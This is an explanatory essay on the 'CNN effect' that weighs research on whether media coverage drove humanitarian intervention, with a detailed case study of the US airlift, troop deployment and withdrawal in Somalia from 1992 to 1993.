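# The CNN effect and its limits: media coverage, humanitarian intervention and warnings about AI

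## What the CNN effect is and how researchers test for it

The CNN effect is the claim that news coverage, especially live television, causes governments to change their foreign policy. It is named after the American 24-hour news channel, but people use the term for the news media in general. *From Pictures to Policy* (Franks, 2015) dates the term to the Gulf War of 1991. Most of the debate concerns humanitarian intervention, meaning the use or threat of military force in another country with the stated aim of protecting or aiding its people. Franks finds an earlier version of the idea in the 1870s, when newspaper reports of Turkish massacres of Bulgarian Christians drew the former prime minister William Gladstone back into politics to campaign for British action. Two things seemed new in the 1990s. Pictures could be broadcast live from almost anywhere, and the end of the Cold War had left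 Western governments less sure which distant conflicts were their business.

The case that made the claim famous came within weeks of the Gulf War. In March 1991 Saddam Hussein's remaining forces put down a Shiite rising in southern Iraq and then a Kurdish one in the north. About a million Kurds fled toward the borders, and Western television showed them huddled on cold mountainsides. The United States had stood by while the rebellions failed, but in mid-April the policy changed. The Middle East chronicle Fanack describes a "safe haven" near the towns of Zakho and Dohuk, a no-fly zone north of the 36th parallel, and American, British and French air patrols from a base in Turkey. Western troops entered the haven, and the Iraqi army had to leave it.

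The sociologist Martin Shaw credits television with bringing about the safe havens in the Kurdish crisis, which he treats as the major precedent for the interventions of the decade. His evidence in *Civil Society and Media in Global Crises* (1996), which Robinson sets out and criticises in *The CNN effect* (1999), is a close reading of news bulletins. Shaw found that coverage grew steadily more hostile to Western inaction, and that reporters contrasted the refugees' suffering and their faith in Western leaders with those leaders' evasions. In his view, this produced a challenge to the leaders "which it became impossible for them to ignore".

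Two of the people who made American policy gave more weight to Turkey than to television. *Clarifying the CNN Effect* (1997), by the political scientist Steven Livingston, reports his interviews with Brent Scowcroft, President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser, and James Baker, the secretary of state. Scowcroft said the White House was cynical about the media because their attention moves on if a government waits. It took Turkey more seriously. Turkey was a NATO ally fighting a guerrilla war against Kurds of its own, and it dreaded a permanent population of Iraqi Kurds on its border. With only the television pictures to go on, Scowcroft said, "I don't know what our response would have been". Baker said that once the refugees were in Turkey, it was important to get them back to Iraq. He also agreed that during the rebellions the policy had been to stay out, whatever the pictures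 showed.

Robinson objects that Shaw studied the news carefully but hardly looked at the policy-making, so he had no way of finding another motive. The Turkish explanation is also supported by evidence beyond the word of two officials. Gruesome pictures were already coming out of northern Iraq in March, but policy did not change. The policy eventually adopted suited Turkey, because havens inside Iraq drew the refugees away from the border. Robinson makes this last point in *Media as a Driving Force in International Politics*, an overview for the website E-International Relations, where he concludes that northern Iraq was not a case of the CNN effect.

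That is probably right about Washington. The timing does little to show which explanation is correct, though, because the refugees reached the border and appeared on television in the same weeks, so both explanations predict a change in April. Scowcroft and Baker also speak for only one government, and television may well have mattered more in London. The safe-haven plan came from the British prime minister, John Major, and Kurdistan 24, a Kurdish news outlet, describes members of Parliament as horrified by the reports when a veteran Conservative pledged overwhelming support for the plan on 15 April.

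### Three claims under one name

Livingston thinks much of the confusion comes from writers who slide between different meanings of the term. He separates three.

Coverage may also have an agenda-setting effect, moving an issue up the list of what senior officials deal with. A famine or a massacre that middle-ranking officials would have handled as routine business then reaches the president. Baker complained of this, saying that television too often determines what counts as a crisis. The controversy about humanitarian intervention rests on this version, because only agenda-setting could explain why a government acts in a place it would otherwise have left alone. Livingston considers it the most doubtful of the three effects. Most relief operations go ahead with no cameras present, and some of the famous interventions, including the one in northern Iraq, had strategic motives.

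The accelerant effect is the more modest claim that coverage shortens the time officials take to decide. Baker recalled having to state a position with no time to reflect. Marlin Fitzwater, a presidential press secretary, said that in most international crises the White House now virtually cut out the State Department's country specialists, whose reports arrived too late for the basic decisions. People usually tell such stories as warnings and contrast them with the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when President Kennedy had six days to deliberate before the public knew about it. Livingston points to the end of that crisis, when a diplomatic message took six to eight hours to get from Moscow to Washington. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, feared an American attack in the meantime, so he had his final message read out on Radio Moscow. A CBS correspondent translated it live while Kennedy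 listened.

Coverage can also make a policy already under way harder to sustain, which Livingston calls the impediment effect. Pictures of casualties may wear down public support. Colin Powell, the top American military officer during the Gulf War, doubted that this happens automatically. He thought people who believe in the cause might only get angrier. Coverage can also impede an operation by revealing military information to the enemy. During the Gulf War, an American network reported an artillery duel between the Iraqis and the 82nd Airborne Division as it was happening. A competent enemy would have learned from the report that the division had moved far to the west, where the main attack was being prepared.

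A single policy can be subject to all three effects at different times, and each effect needs its own evidence. To show agenda-setting, a researcher has to argue that the government would not have acted without the coverage. To show the accelerant effect, the researcher only has to argue that the government would have acted later. Evidence of the accelerant effect is often mistaken for evidence of agenda-setting, because in both cases a decision closely follows a wave of reports. Livingston adds that the influence of coverage depends on the kind of operation. He distinguishes eight kinds, from conventional war to relief work with the consent of the local parties, and thinks it highly unlikely that news content alone could take the United States into a conventional war. Robinson's overview supports the general pattern that coverage can have more influence on an operation when the political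 risk is lower.

### Why coverage might follow officials

A large body of research on journalism suggests that influence runs the other way, with governments shaping the news. Its best-known finding is indexing, the tendency of journalists to keep their coverage within the range of views voiced by officials and legislators. The term comes from the American political scientist W. Lance Bennett. His *Toward a Theory of Press-State Relations in the United States* (1990) describes a breakfast at which he asked the NBC anchor Tom Brokaw why the network had nearly stopped covering El Salvador once Congress stopped arguing about it. Brokaw asked in return what the media were supposed to do after Congress fell silent, which Bennett took as a sincere question. Reporters depend on officials for most of their material, and following the official debate gives them a rule they can defend to an editor,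 an owner or an angry reader. They may well consider the rule democratic, since the people elected those officials.

Bennett tested the idea on Nicaragua, where the Reagan administration wanted to arm the "contra" rebels against a left-wing government. A majority in the House of Representatives resisted for about three years, then gave way in 1986 after a campaign accusing vulnerable members of being soft on communism. Opinion polls still showed most Americans opposed, so an independent watchdog press should have kept up or increased its criticism. Bennett and two coders worked through 2,148 *New York Times* articles and editorials from January 1983 to October 1986 and found 1,177 opinions on contra policy. In the news stories, 604 of 889 opinions came from American government sources and only 139 from domestic sources outside government, including polls. When the House gave way, opponents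 from outside government almost disappeared from the paper, and a few of its editorials came to support the policy, which the paper had strongly opposed.

Daniel Hallin had reached a similar result for the Vietnam War, the war people most often blame television for losing. *Theorizing the Influence of Media on World Politics* (Robinson, 2001) summarises his argument. Hallin pictured three zones around any political issue: consensus, legitimate controversy and deviance. Reporters work in the first two and rarely enter the third. Critical reporting on Vietnam appeared only after part of the Washington elite had turned against the war, which moved the subject from consensus to legitimate controversy.

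The stronger view is "manufacturing consent," a phrase made famous by Noam Chomsky and Edward Herman, who hold that the media work mainly to win support for what dominant elites already want. Robinson notes that the label covers two positions. In the elite version, to which he assigns Bennett and Hallin, news reflects the views of the whole political class, so journalists can criticize a president when other powerful people do. In the executive version, news stays within the administration's outlook. Robert Entman's comparison of how American news covered two airliner shootdowns is often cited to support the executive version. In the 1980s the Soviet Union shot down a Korean passenger plane and the United States shot down an Iranian one, both through military mistakes. American news treated the first as a moral outrage and the second as a technical failure.

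Both views predict that officials' positions shape coverage, the reverse of the influence that the CNN effect describes. If indexing is right, a wave of critical reports results from disagreement that already exists among officials. The executive version predicts no such wave, because journalists censor themselves and see events much as the government does.

The evidence for indexing is good, but it is weakest for the 1990s, the years that matter here. Zaller and Chiu (1999), in *Government's Little Helper*, compared opinion in Congress with the slant of *Time* and *Newsweek* across 35 foreign policy crises from 1945 to 1991. Hawkish Congresses tended to coincide with hawkish coverage, with a correlation of 0.63 (1 would be a perfect match). They then added seven crises from the 1990s, including the aid to the Kurds, and for these the slope of the relationship was only about a fifth as steep.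 They attribute the difference to the absence of a communist enemy, since the link had always been loose in crises without one. Seven cases is a small sample, and one person coded both the magazines and Congress for them. Still, in their reading of the 1990s stories, reporters had begun to rely on a wider set of sources, such as aid workers and foreign diplomats. These sources have the most to tell reporters in humanitarian crises.

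Robinson's more basic objection is that "news sources do not disprove news effects". Suppose a mid-level official persuades a network to cover a famine, and the pictures lead the president to intervene. The coverage still affected policy, even though the story began inside the government. Livingston and Todd Eachus, in a study of Somalia, would not call this a CNN effect, because officials rather than journalists set the agenda. But who prompted the coverage matters very little to someone who wants to know why governments intervene.

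### Robinson's model

Robinson's policy-media interaction model is meant to explain when coverage follows policy and when it leads it. The model builds on indexing, in which critical coverage is unlikely while officials and legislators agree on a policy, and both sides get into the news when they disagree. Reporting can then take a side through framing, the way a report presents an event, including who is to blame and whether anything can be done. Robinson looks for critical and empathy framing, which sides with the victims and faults the government for not acting. Framing can also discourage intervention. Robinson cites coverage of Liberia's civil war in the 1990s, which presented the country as a bizarre "Heart of Darkness" and so lowered the pressure on Western politicians.

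The other variable is policy certainty, the degree to which a government has a settled policy and its members agree on it. Robinson treats policy as the outcome of bargaining within the executive, among the president, advisers and departments. Policy is uncertain when an issue arises suddenly and nobody has a policy for it, when parts of the executive disagree, or when they have adopted a vague policy to hide their disagreement. Critical coverage can more easily influence a government in that state. Officials who want a change can use the coverage against their colleagues, ministers without a policy may produce one mainly to have something to announce, and the press office has no agreed line to respond with. A government with a settled policy can answer the same coverage with a prepared case and a large publicity operation, and it will usually try harder to win support for what it is already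 doing.

In *The News Media and Intervention*, Robinson (2000) measured the amount of coverage by counting articles per day in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times*, noting which reached the front page, and adding up minutes on the CBS evening news. He studied the run-up to the American decision in Somalia and Bosnia, the two weeks after it in Somalia, and about eight weeks of the air campaign in Kosovo. He classed coverage as extensive if it stayed on the front pages and in the television headlines for several days. He then judged whether the reports were empathetic towards the people suffering and whether they were critical of the government, openly or by implication. To assess policy certainty, he looked at whether the executive kept to one position or was still debating what to do. Finally, he checked his conclusion against other accounts of the decision, including those of people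 who took part.

| Policy inside the executive | Coverage | What the model predicts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncertain | Extensive, critical, on the victims' side | Coverage can push the government into acting |
| Uncertain | Mixed or distancing | Coverage reflects the dispute among officials without deciding it |
| Certain | Extensive, critical, on the victims' side | The government resists and works harder to sell its policy |
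| Certain | Supportive | Coverage follows the decision and builds support for it |

The first row is the CNN effect and the last is manufacturing consent, so the model applies each theory to different cases. Robinson again uses Vietnam as his example. The historian David Culbert had challenged Hallin by citing people who said that television did affect them. An adviser to President Johnson believed that a February 1968 broadcast by the CBS anchor Walter Cronkite, which called the war a stalemate, had a huge impact on the president. In Robinson's view, both scholars can be right. Critical coverage followed the split among officials, as Hallin said. But by then the administration was itself divided over whether to escalate, and coverage that leaned toward the critics could determine which side won. Robinson calls this application speculative and leaves open whether the coverage as a whole took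 sides.

Robinson deliberately uses the model to test a strong claim about influence, that coverage can compel a government to act by making inaction politically damaging. He sets aside the weaker effect of a president seeing one terrible report and feeling inclined to help. His own case studies gave mixed answers. Coverage followed the decision in Somalia, probably helped to bring about an American threat of air strikes in Bosnia in 1995, and could not bring ground troops into Kosovo. *The Policy-Media Interaction Model* (Robinson, 2000) describes the Bosnia and Kosovo comparison as a plausibility probe, a first check on whether the idea deserves a proper test.

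Policy certainty is the weak point of Robinson's model. Shaw thought that the end of the Cold War had brought a general loss of certainty, while the journalist Nik Gowing wrote of brief moments of "policy panic". Shaw's view implies that television could have influenced policy at any time in the 1990s, and Gowing's implies that it hardly ever could. Robinson defines certainty more tightly than either, but researchers applying his definition already know whether the government intervened, and they can easily find hesitation in the record of a government that later changed its mind. Media coverage and policy certainty are also not independent. Robinson accepts that hostile coverage may lead officials to doubt their own policy, in which case some of the uncertainty that the model treats as a condition for media influence is a result of it. A massacre can also cause both the coverage and the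 uncertainty without either affecting the other.

### Ways of testing the claim

The simplest test is to compare the dates of coverage with the dates of decisions. If the networks ignored a country until the president announced an operation there, their reports did not cause the announcement in any straightforward way. If the reports came first, that proves much less, because they may share a cause with the decision, as when the flight of the Kurds produced both television pictures and a problem for Turkey. Decisions are also hard to date, because the public record usually shows when they were announced, and officials may have made them days or weeks earlier.

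Researchers also code the content of coverage, which a count of stories doesn't capture. Zaller and Chiu had three students rate 25 newsmagazine paragraphs per crisis as hawkish, dovish or neutral, based on how an ordinary American of the time would have taken each one. Each coder's scores correlated with the others' at about 0.75, which is respectable for such a subjective task. Such coding can't measure the effect on a reader or a minister. The results also depend on the standard used. *Revising the Indexing Hypothesis*, a study by Scott Althaus and colleagues of coverage of an American crisis with Libya, distinguishes a proportional standard from a parametric one. Roughly, the proportional standard requires each view to get airtime in line with its share of official opinion, while the parametric standard requires only that coverage stay within the official range. The two predict very different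 results, so the same articles can count as evidence for or against indexing.

One way to test for the effect is to ask the people who made the decisions, as Gowing did at length. Officials told him that coverage seldom changed strategy, such as whether to intervene. More often it changed tactics, and most often it led to cosmetic gestures, such as flying a few injured children out of a war zone, which governments made to deflect pressure for anything bigger. Other interview studies are harder to use. Robinson complains that Warren Strobel's book credits the media with both a strong influence and a supplementary role on the same page, and also denies that they cause intervention.

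Franks reports the scholar Susan Carruthers's objection that any politician worth the name will claim to have stood firm under unreasonable pressure from the media. This applies to Scowcroft and Baker as much as to anyone. Interviews with civil servants may be more reliable, because civil servants have less of a public reputation to protect. Scott, Bunce and Wright (2021) took this approach in *The Influence of News Coverage on Humanitarian Aid*, interviewing 30 senior policymakers in 16 large donor countries. According to City, University of London's *16 country study shows how news shapes governments humanitarian aid* (2021), they found that intense national coverage can raise emergency aid whether or not the crisis merits it, because it prompts the public, charities and elected politicians to press the government for money. This finding concerns aid budgets, where a wrong decision does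 far less harm than a wrong decision about troops.

All of these methods face the same problem. Severe crises get more coverage and more help, and would do so even if coverage had no influence on governments. Comparing similar crises only partly solves this problem. Franks compares a cyclone and flood in the Indian state of Orissa in 1999 with the Mozambique floods of 2000. The Mozambique floods produced dramatic pictures of helicopters rescuing people from trees, and a British appeal raised more than £30 million. Orissa had little television coverage, and its appeal raised about £7 million. However, the Indian government both restricted journalists' access and did not usually ask for international aid. For official aid, at least, one policy could explain both the limited coverage and the limited response.

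A better comparison uses chance differences in news coverage. If an unrelated event fills the news on the day a disaster strikes, the disaster gets less airtime for reasons unrelated to its severity or to the government concerned. Researchers can then attribute any difference in the response to the coverage. Economists have applied this approach, called the instrumental-variable method, to disaster relief. It requires hundreds of comparable events, and there have been too few military interventions for that, so researchers still rely on older methods to study them.

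Those older methods are especially likely to mislead when officials anticipate coverage or avoid crises. A government that expects terrible pictures may act before they appear. The timeline will then show a decision followed by coverage, and a researcher will count it as evidence against the CNN effect, although fear of coverage drove the decision. Officials may also play down an incident if they expect little support for acting on it. Zaller and Chiu give the example of the *Pueblo*, an American navy ship that North Korea seized in 1968. President Johnson played the incident down, perhaps because he doubted that the press and Congress would follow him into a second crisis during the Vietnam War. As a result, it was missing from the standard list of crises from which Zaller and Chiu drew their cases. The list does include the Gulf War, which Bush would probably not have fought without expecting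 support. They admit that this is speculation. If they are right, researchers who study only the crises that happened will overestimate how obedient the press is.

The other habit is to blame television for a choice that the government wanted to make anyway. Franks cites Nicholas Wheeler's point that policymakers can use coverage to build support for an intervention they favour for other reasons. An official can brief reporters before the announcement and say afterwards that the pictures left no alternative. Researchers then find that sympathetic coverage of the victims came before the decision, and the officials they interview say that it forced the government to act. Minutes and memos from before the first broadcasts could reveal the mistake, but governments tend to keep those closed for decades.

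## Somalia, 1992 to 1993: sending the troops and bringing them home

Some of those minutes and memos are now public for Somalia, which people cite more often than any other case of the CNN effect, to explain both why American troops were sent and why they came home. Two presidents made three separate decisions. George H. W. Bush chose a food airlift in August 1992 and ground troops that November, and Bill Clinton announced the withdrawal on 7 October 1993. The usual account, which runs these decisions together, is that American troops went in during December 1992 because of pictures of starving children and came home after October 1993 because of pictures of a dead American soldier.

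The famine followed the fall of the dictator Mohammed Siad Barre, who fled the capital, Mogadishu, in January 1991. The clans that had driven him out fought each other, a severe drought struck, and armed gangs seized food and used it as money. By July 1992 the UN's envoy thought that 1.5 million people faced imminent starvation. The American government had long known about the hunger, and Livingston points out that its aid agencies shipped 12,000 tons of food to Somalia in 1991, well before the networks took an interest. But the government did not want to do much more. In *The Effort to Save Somalia*, an official history based on the files of the military's Joint Staff, Walter Poole (2005) writes that Washington would have had to pay 31 percent of the cost of any UN force. Washington hoped that Saudi Arabia and other neighbours would contribute instead.

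### The airlift, August 1992

In *Television News and American Intervention in Somalia* (1997), the political scientist Jonathan Mermin compared the timing of evening news coverage on ABC, CBS and NBC with the timing of events in Washington. Lyn Graybill, who had first believed that television explained why the United States went into Somalia and stayed out of Rwanda, sets out his results in *CNN Made Me Do (Not Do) It* (2004). Mermin found that the networks ran only three full stories in the first half of 1992, on 5 January, 27 February and 2 March, with grim forecasts of how many people would starve. He argues that stories broadcast five to seven months before the airlift could hardly have caused it. ABC's late-night programme *Nightline* also covered Somalia in January, and its anchor, Ted Koppel, told viewers that they had a moral obligation to know what was happening. Steven Livingston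 and Todd Eachus's study of Somalia, *Humanitarian Crises and U.S. Foreign Policy* (1995), found no evidence that senior officials changed anything in response.

Coverage picked up in late July, and so did activity in Washington.

| 1992 | Official action | Full network stories |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 22 July | Senator Nancy Kassebaum urges a UN security force at a House hearing on hunger | ABC, the same evening |
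| 27 July | The White House calls for urgent international attention; the Security Council votes for a food airlift | |
| 31 July | | CBS |
| 3 August | The Senate passes a resolution urging a UN force | |
| 10 August | The House passes a resolution on Somalia | |
| 12 August | The UN announces 500 troops to guard relief supplies; Bush approves an American airlift | |
| 13 August | Clinton, then a presidential candidate, calls Somalia an important issue | ABC |
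| 14 August | The White House announces the airlift | |

Livingston and Eachus found that Bush decided on the airlift on 12 August, in meetings with James Baker, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney and Brent Scowcroft. That was a day before the ABC story that looks like the best evidence for television's influence, and two days before the White House announced the airlift. After the announcement, the number of network stories they counted rose about fivefold almost overnight. An NBC executive said at the time that the network would cover Somalia more because the relief effort was growing. The increase was even sharper on CNN, which had run almost nothing on Somalia in the weeks before the announcement.

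A few people had pressed for action before any of this. The best known is Smith Hempstone, the American ambassador to Kenya, who visited Somali refugees in June and described what he saw in a message that became known as the "Cable from Hell". It made the famine vivid to the president without television pictures. Bush wrote in the margin that it was "very, very upsetting" and asked for more information. But Hempstone also warned the government, in an appraisal quoted by Poole, to think again before getting stuck in a quagmire. Joint Staff officers, who opposed getting involved in Somalia, copied his words into several of their own papers, and his warning became their favourite argument for staying out.

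The Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, the part of the American aid agency that dealt with famines, did want intervention and had allies in Congress. *Working Case Study* (2020), by Loren DeJonge Schulman of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes what they did. In July, Kassebaum went to Mogadishu with the head of the disaster office. She was the senior Republican on the Senate's Africa subcommittee, so her criticism of a Republican president was news. She testified on 22 July and appeared that evening on public television's *NewsHour* and in a long report on ABC. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Paul Simon, backed her, saying he did not want to wait for a Democratic administration before the country did more. Mermin concludes that Somalia would not have got onto the news without legislators like these, which is what indexing would predict.

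Officials inside the administration also used the media to influence policy. Andrew Natsios, a senior official at the aid agency, gave many interviews in early 1992. He told the journalist Warren Strobel that he had deliberately used the news media to educate policymakers and "to drive policy". Strobel's article *The CNN Effect* (1996), based on nearly a hundred interviews with officials, soldiers, aid workers and reporters, also quotes Herman Cohen, the State Department's top official for Africa. Cohen thought that the government had at first manipulated the press and was then manipulated by it.

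Livingston treats this as ordinary bureaucratic politics, in which some officials used reporters to get the attention of other officials. Natsios's choice supports Robinson's reply that coverage can matter no matter who prompts it. Natsios could write memos to his superiors, but he judged that they would pay more attention to a famine on television.

The date of the decision is also less firm than the table suggests. In Poole's account, Bush decided in late July that the United States should play "a leading, visible role", just as pictures of skeletal children were shocking the American public. allAfrica's *Tangled Ties of the Past Shaped U.S.-Somali Relations* also traces the growing pressure to late July, when the pictures started to appear. A new interdepartmental working group met on 30 July. When a more senior committee met on 12 August, a member of the White House staff reported that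 the president's people wanted the country to be seen leading the relief. Whenever the discussion turned to costs and limits, Cohen interrupted: "Remember, people are dying." A Defense Department official left saying that the only question was how much would be done. If Bush made the decision in late July, ABC's report of 22 July came before it.

CNN's coverage in May is harder for the sceptics to explain. Two months before Kassebaum's testimony, the channel ran eight reports in two weeks that presented the famine as a disaster the United States could and should do something about. Mermin's finding that this framing appeared in Washington before it appeared on television therefore holds only for the three older networks. Livingston and Eachus's count starts in July, so it misses the May reports. Mermin allows that CNN may have had some influence on Kassebaum and Simon behind the scenes, but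 nobody seems to have established whether either of them saw the coverage.

Television was at most one of several pressures in August. Bush was running for re-election against an opponent who had begun to mention Somalia. The UN secretary-general, Boutros Boutros-Ghali, had complained that the West cared only about a "rich man's war" in the former Yugoslavia, a remark that, according to *The Western Media and Africa*, stung Western governments. An airlift was also a modest commitment, since the first estimate for sixty days was under $10 million and the planes would land only where it seemed safe. Coverage probably had a modest agenda-setting effect, helping a small group of officials and legislators win an argument they were already making.

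### Ground troops, November 1992

The airlift went badly, mostly without television coverage. From mid-August to mid-September the networks gave Somalia 55 minutes. From then until 8 November, as the presidential election took over the news, they gave it 250 seconds. During those weeks, Poole records, looters were seizing food soon after it landed. The UN had sent 500 Pakistani soldiers to guard it, but Mohammed Farah Aideed, the city's strongest warlord, would not let them leave Mogadishu airport. On 13 November the airport came under heavy fire. Three days later a new UN envoy reported that perhaps only a fifth of the supplies were reaching the people who needed them. The airlift's cost for sixty days had meanwhile tripled to about $30 million. The American policy was visibly failing, and the military planned to stop flying on 25 January.

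Robinson looked at coverage in the three weeks before 25 November, the day Bush decided to send ground troops. He had picked Somalia as an easy case for the CNN effect and expected heavy coverage. CBS gave the country three and a half minutes on its evening news, or about ten seconds a day. The *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* together ran an average of 0.8 articles a day, and Somalia made the front page twice. In the two weeks after the decision, CBS broadcast nearly 132 minutes and the two papers ran nine articles a day. Robinson concluded that there had been too little coverage before the decision to have forced it.

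Mermin, who looked at all three networks, found slightly more coverage, with four full stories between 9 and 24 November, again prompted by legislators. On 9 November, Kassebaum, Simon and a third senator, Harris Wofford, held a press conference to call for further action. Congressman John Lewis led a delegation to Somalia, and at a press conference on 18 November its members described conditions there as "an affront to humanity". CNAS connects the delegation's briefings with long network reports on 18 and 21 November. Members of Congress also came back from such visits with first-hand reports that something could be done. With the American embassy in Mogadishu closed since 1991, officials who opposed intervention had been able to describe the war as the product of ancient hatreds that no outsider could settle.

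Robinson complains that Mermin, and Livingston and Eachus before him, assumed that coverage had triggered the operation and argued only about who had produced it. Robinson's own figures challenge that assumption more directly, because a story that hardly anyone has broadcast cannot put much public pressure on a president, whatever its source. Daniel McSweeney's student dissertation, *The CNN Effect and Somalia* (2011), also cites a survey in which only 30 percent of Americans said they were following Somalia closely that autumn, compared with 90 percent by January.

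Intervention became possible when the military changed its position. For months the Joint Staff had resisted sending ground troops, while the State Department wanted them to guard airfields and feeding centres. Jon Western gives the best-known account of the military's reversal in *Sources of Humanitarian Intervention* (2002), on which CNAS draws. In his account, Admiral David Jeremiah, the second-ranking officer in the armed forces, "shocked" a committee of senior officials from the main departments on 21 November by saying that if they wanted an intervention, the military could do it with 30,000 troops. But the committee's minutes, now public, date the meeting to 20 November and record Lieutenant General Barry McCaffrey speaking for the Joint Staff. McCaffrey said he had instructions from his senior leadership and called the intervention "a doable mission".

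Parts of the military still opposed a large intervention as late as 24 November, when officers on the Joint Staff drafted a paper that called an invasion "overkill" and recommended a smaller show of strength, with Marines offshore and UN troops concentrated in Mogadishu. They cited CNN as a reason not to invade, writing that killing teenage bandits to save starving children "will not sell well on CNN". At the White House the next morning, Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, recommended the large American-led force anyway, though Poole describes him as reluctant. Powell thought that things had deteriorated so far that only a large intervention would work, if the president was determined to act. He also warned that it would be hard to get out. Bush chose the large force.

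Researchers disagree about why the generals changed their position. In Western's interpretation, Clinton's election victory on 3 November mattered a great deal. Clinton had shown an interest in intervening in both Somalia and Bosnia, and after he held his first foreign policy meetings with Bush and Powell, on 18 and 19 November, Bush and Powell may have concluded that some intervention was coming whatever they did. Powell thought Somalia the more manageable of the two. The timetable, however, weakens the idea that Somalia was a way to avoid Bosnia. Scowcroft wanted the troops out of Somalia by 20 January, the day Bush would leave office. Powell and Cheney told him this was impossible, but even an operation of several months would have left Clinton free to act in Bosnia later in 1993.

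The minutes suggest a different worry. The State Department was proposing a larger UN force with no American ground troops, and Paul Wolfowitz, a senior Pentagon official, objected that this was "likely to suck us in on the ground". If the UN soldiers got into trouble, Americans would have to rescue them at a time and place chosen by Aideed. The military preferred to go in first, with overwhelming numbers and a limited mission, and then hand over to the UN. This explanation doesn't depend on television coverage, and it fits the failing airlift and the attack on the airport better than Western's does.

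Officials who took part in the decision nevertheless credited television. Lawrence Eagleburger, the acting secretary of state, said that it had a great deal to do with Bush's decision. He also cited intense pressure from a few members of Congress, particularly Kassebaum. Since Kassebaum exerted much of her pressure through television, his two explanations are hard to separate. Poole, too, writes that public sentiment "obviously shaped" the decision and that television made the tragedy vivid. But he worked from military files and interviews and did not measure what had been broadcast. His claim that graphic accounts of starvation were driving policy that autumn fits poorly with Robinson's figure of ten seconds of coverage a day.

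Bush gave the most direct testimony that television influenced him. In 1999 he recalled watching television with his wife in the weeks after he lost the election and seeing "those starving kids". He said he then called in Powell and Cheney and told them that they had to do something. Powell remembered the mid-November meeting, but said that neither Bush nor Scowcroft had seemed eager to send soldiers. Bush was recalling events from seven years earlier, and the story flatters him. Still, the networks ran four full stories in a fortnight, and he could easily have seen one. Robinson's test leaves out this weaker kind of influence.

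The three-week window also leaves out the summer's pictures and the 55 minutes on the airlift, and people can remember a famine for longer than that. In *Media vs. Military*, a 1998 interview on the radio program Common Ground, Strobel allowed that pictures of starving children may have had some role in sending Americans abroad, during what he called a very narrow window in time. If coverage had a slow influence, it most likely worked through the airlift. If it helped bring the airlift about, it also helped make the famine an American responsibility, and in November officials were choosing between a bigger commitment and a public failure. This is plausible, but each step gives coverage a weaker role than the claim that it forced Bush to send troops. Most of the August coverage came after the airlift decision, and by November the officials had their own reasons to act. The claim that a wave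 of coverage forced Bush's decision is wrong, because there was no wave. The counts can't show whether he would have asked Powell and Cheney for options if he hadn't seen the pictures of the children.

Once Bush had decided to send troops, media coverage greatly helped him make the case for intervention. According to McSweeney, the two newspapers ran 5.5 articles a day from 26 November to 4 December, when Bush addressed the nation on television, and 15.2 a day from then until the landing on 9 December. CBS broadcast 85 minutes of coverage in those last five days. Robinson found that journalists focused on the suffering and the good the troops would do, and much less on the possible pitfalls. Richard Boucher, then the State Department's spokesman, said that officials therefore had to spend less time arguing for the intervention. Between 66 and 84 percent of Americans supported the deployment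 that winter. The three networks' star anchors flew in, and so many crews were waiting on the beach that their lights gave away the Marines' positions and interfered with their night-vision equipment.

### The withdrawal, October 1993

The operation did what Bush had promised. By 4 May 1993, when the UN took over, food was moving and starvation had practically ended. Reporters left, and coverage on CNN fell sharply. The UN took on a much larger task than the Americans had, including disarming the factions and rebuilding a government. On 5 June, Aideed's men killed 24 Pakistani peacekeepers, and the Security Council authorised the arrest of those responsible. In August, Clinton's defense secretary, Les Aspin, sent a special operations force of about 440 to hunt for Aideed. On 3 October that force raided a building in Mogadishu, lost two helicopters and fought through the night. Eighteen American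 soldiers died and 84 were wounded. On 4 October, television showed a crowd dragging a dead American through the streets, and the battered face of a captured pilot, Michael Durant.

Three days later Clinton announced that the troops would leave. The sequence looks like a typical impediment effect. In the standard account, given by PBS's *Reporting America at War*, the footage rapidly turned the public against the mission. Nik Gowing, who was generally sceptical of television's power, wrote that the pictures forced the withdrawal by way of Congress.

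But Clinton's government had been looking for a way out for some weeks. Strobel stresses that Secretary of State Warren Christopher had told Boutros-Ghali of Washington's wish to leave before anyone had seen the pictures. Poole's files document this almost day by day. On 20 September, Christopher handed Boutros-Ghali a paper proposing a cease-fire, talks with Aideed and an early reduction of the American combat role. Boutros-Ghali refused to let Aideed go unpunished. On 27 September, American spokesmen said publicly that the goal was now to isolate Aideed rather than capture him. The next day, McCaffrey sent Powell an assessment of what would happen to the UN mission if the Americans left in 45, 90 or 180 days. On 30 September, his last day in the job, Powell urged Clinton on a White House balcony to withdraw all American and UN troops.

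Joint Staff officers started a paper on 1 October and finished it on Sunday, 3 October, just as news of the battle was reaching Washington. It recommended taking most American forces out of Somalia by 31 March 1994. On 7 October, Clinton promised that all but a few hundred support personnel would be gone by that date. Poole does not say that the president took his date from the paper, and the date also matches the longest of McCaffrey's three timetables. Either way, the Pentagon already had this schedule before television showed the pictures that are said to have forced it on Clinton.

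Poole, however, finds no sign that anyone had clearly decided to leave before 3 October. Senior officials were adjusting the policy in steps so small that their subordinates did not notice a change. The commanders in Somalia had received no new orders, so the special forces were still raiding buildings six days after spokesmen had announced that capturing Aideed was no longer the aim. Aspin had turned down a request for tanks on the ground that "the trend is going the other way", yet he left the raiders in place. Strobel is right that the administration was moving towards withdrawal, but it might have continued at that pace for a long time.

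Congress was also turning against the mission, and had started earlier. In a hearing on 27 May, Representative Douglas Bereuter said that Americans expected their troops to come home now that food could get through. Republicans criticised the mission all summer, and by September many Democrats had joined them. On 29 September the Senate passed a nonbinding resolution saying that Clinton should obtain its authorization by 15 November if he wanted the deployment to continue. Members of Congress were therefore doing more than passing on their voters' reaction to a piece of film. After the battle, their calls for withdrawal grew too strong for Clinton to ignore, and he told Jeremiah that he was worried about criticism from Congress. Jeremy Rosner, who handled relations with Congress for the White House's national security staff, thought that the lack of any American security interest in Somalia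 shaped events most.

When pollsters asked about immediate withdrawal, only 37 to 43 percent of Americans wanted it. *USA Today* nevertheless reported on 7 October that the nation wanted its troops home immediately, whatever the consequences. An NBC survey the day before had found 64 percent in favour of "withdrawing all" American troops, but its question set no date, so people content to wait six months could say yes. This difference in wording explains much of the gap between the polls. The Christian Science Monitor's *US Public and Somalia* called "withdraw now" a highly incomplete and inaccurate summary of opinion. Clinton's plan was thus closer to majority opinion than an instant departure would have been.

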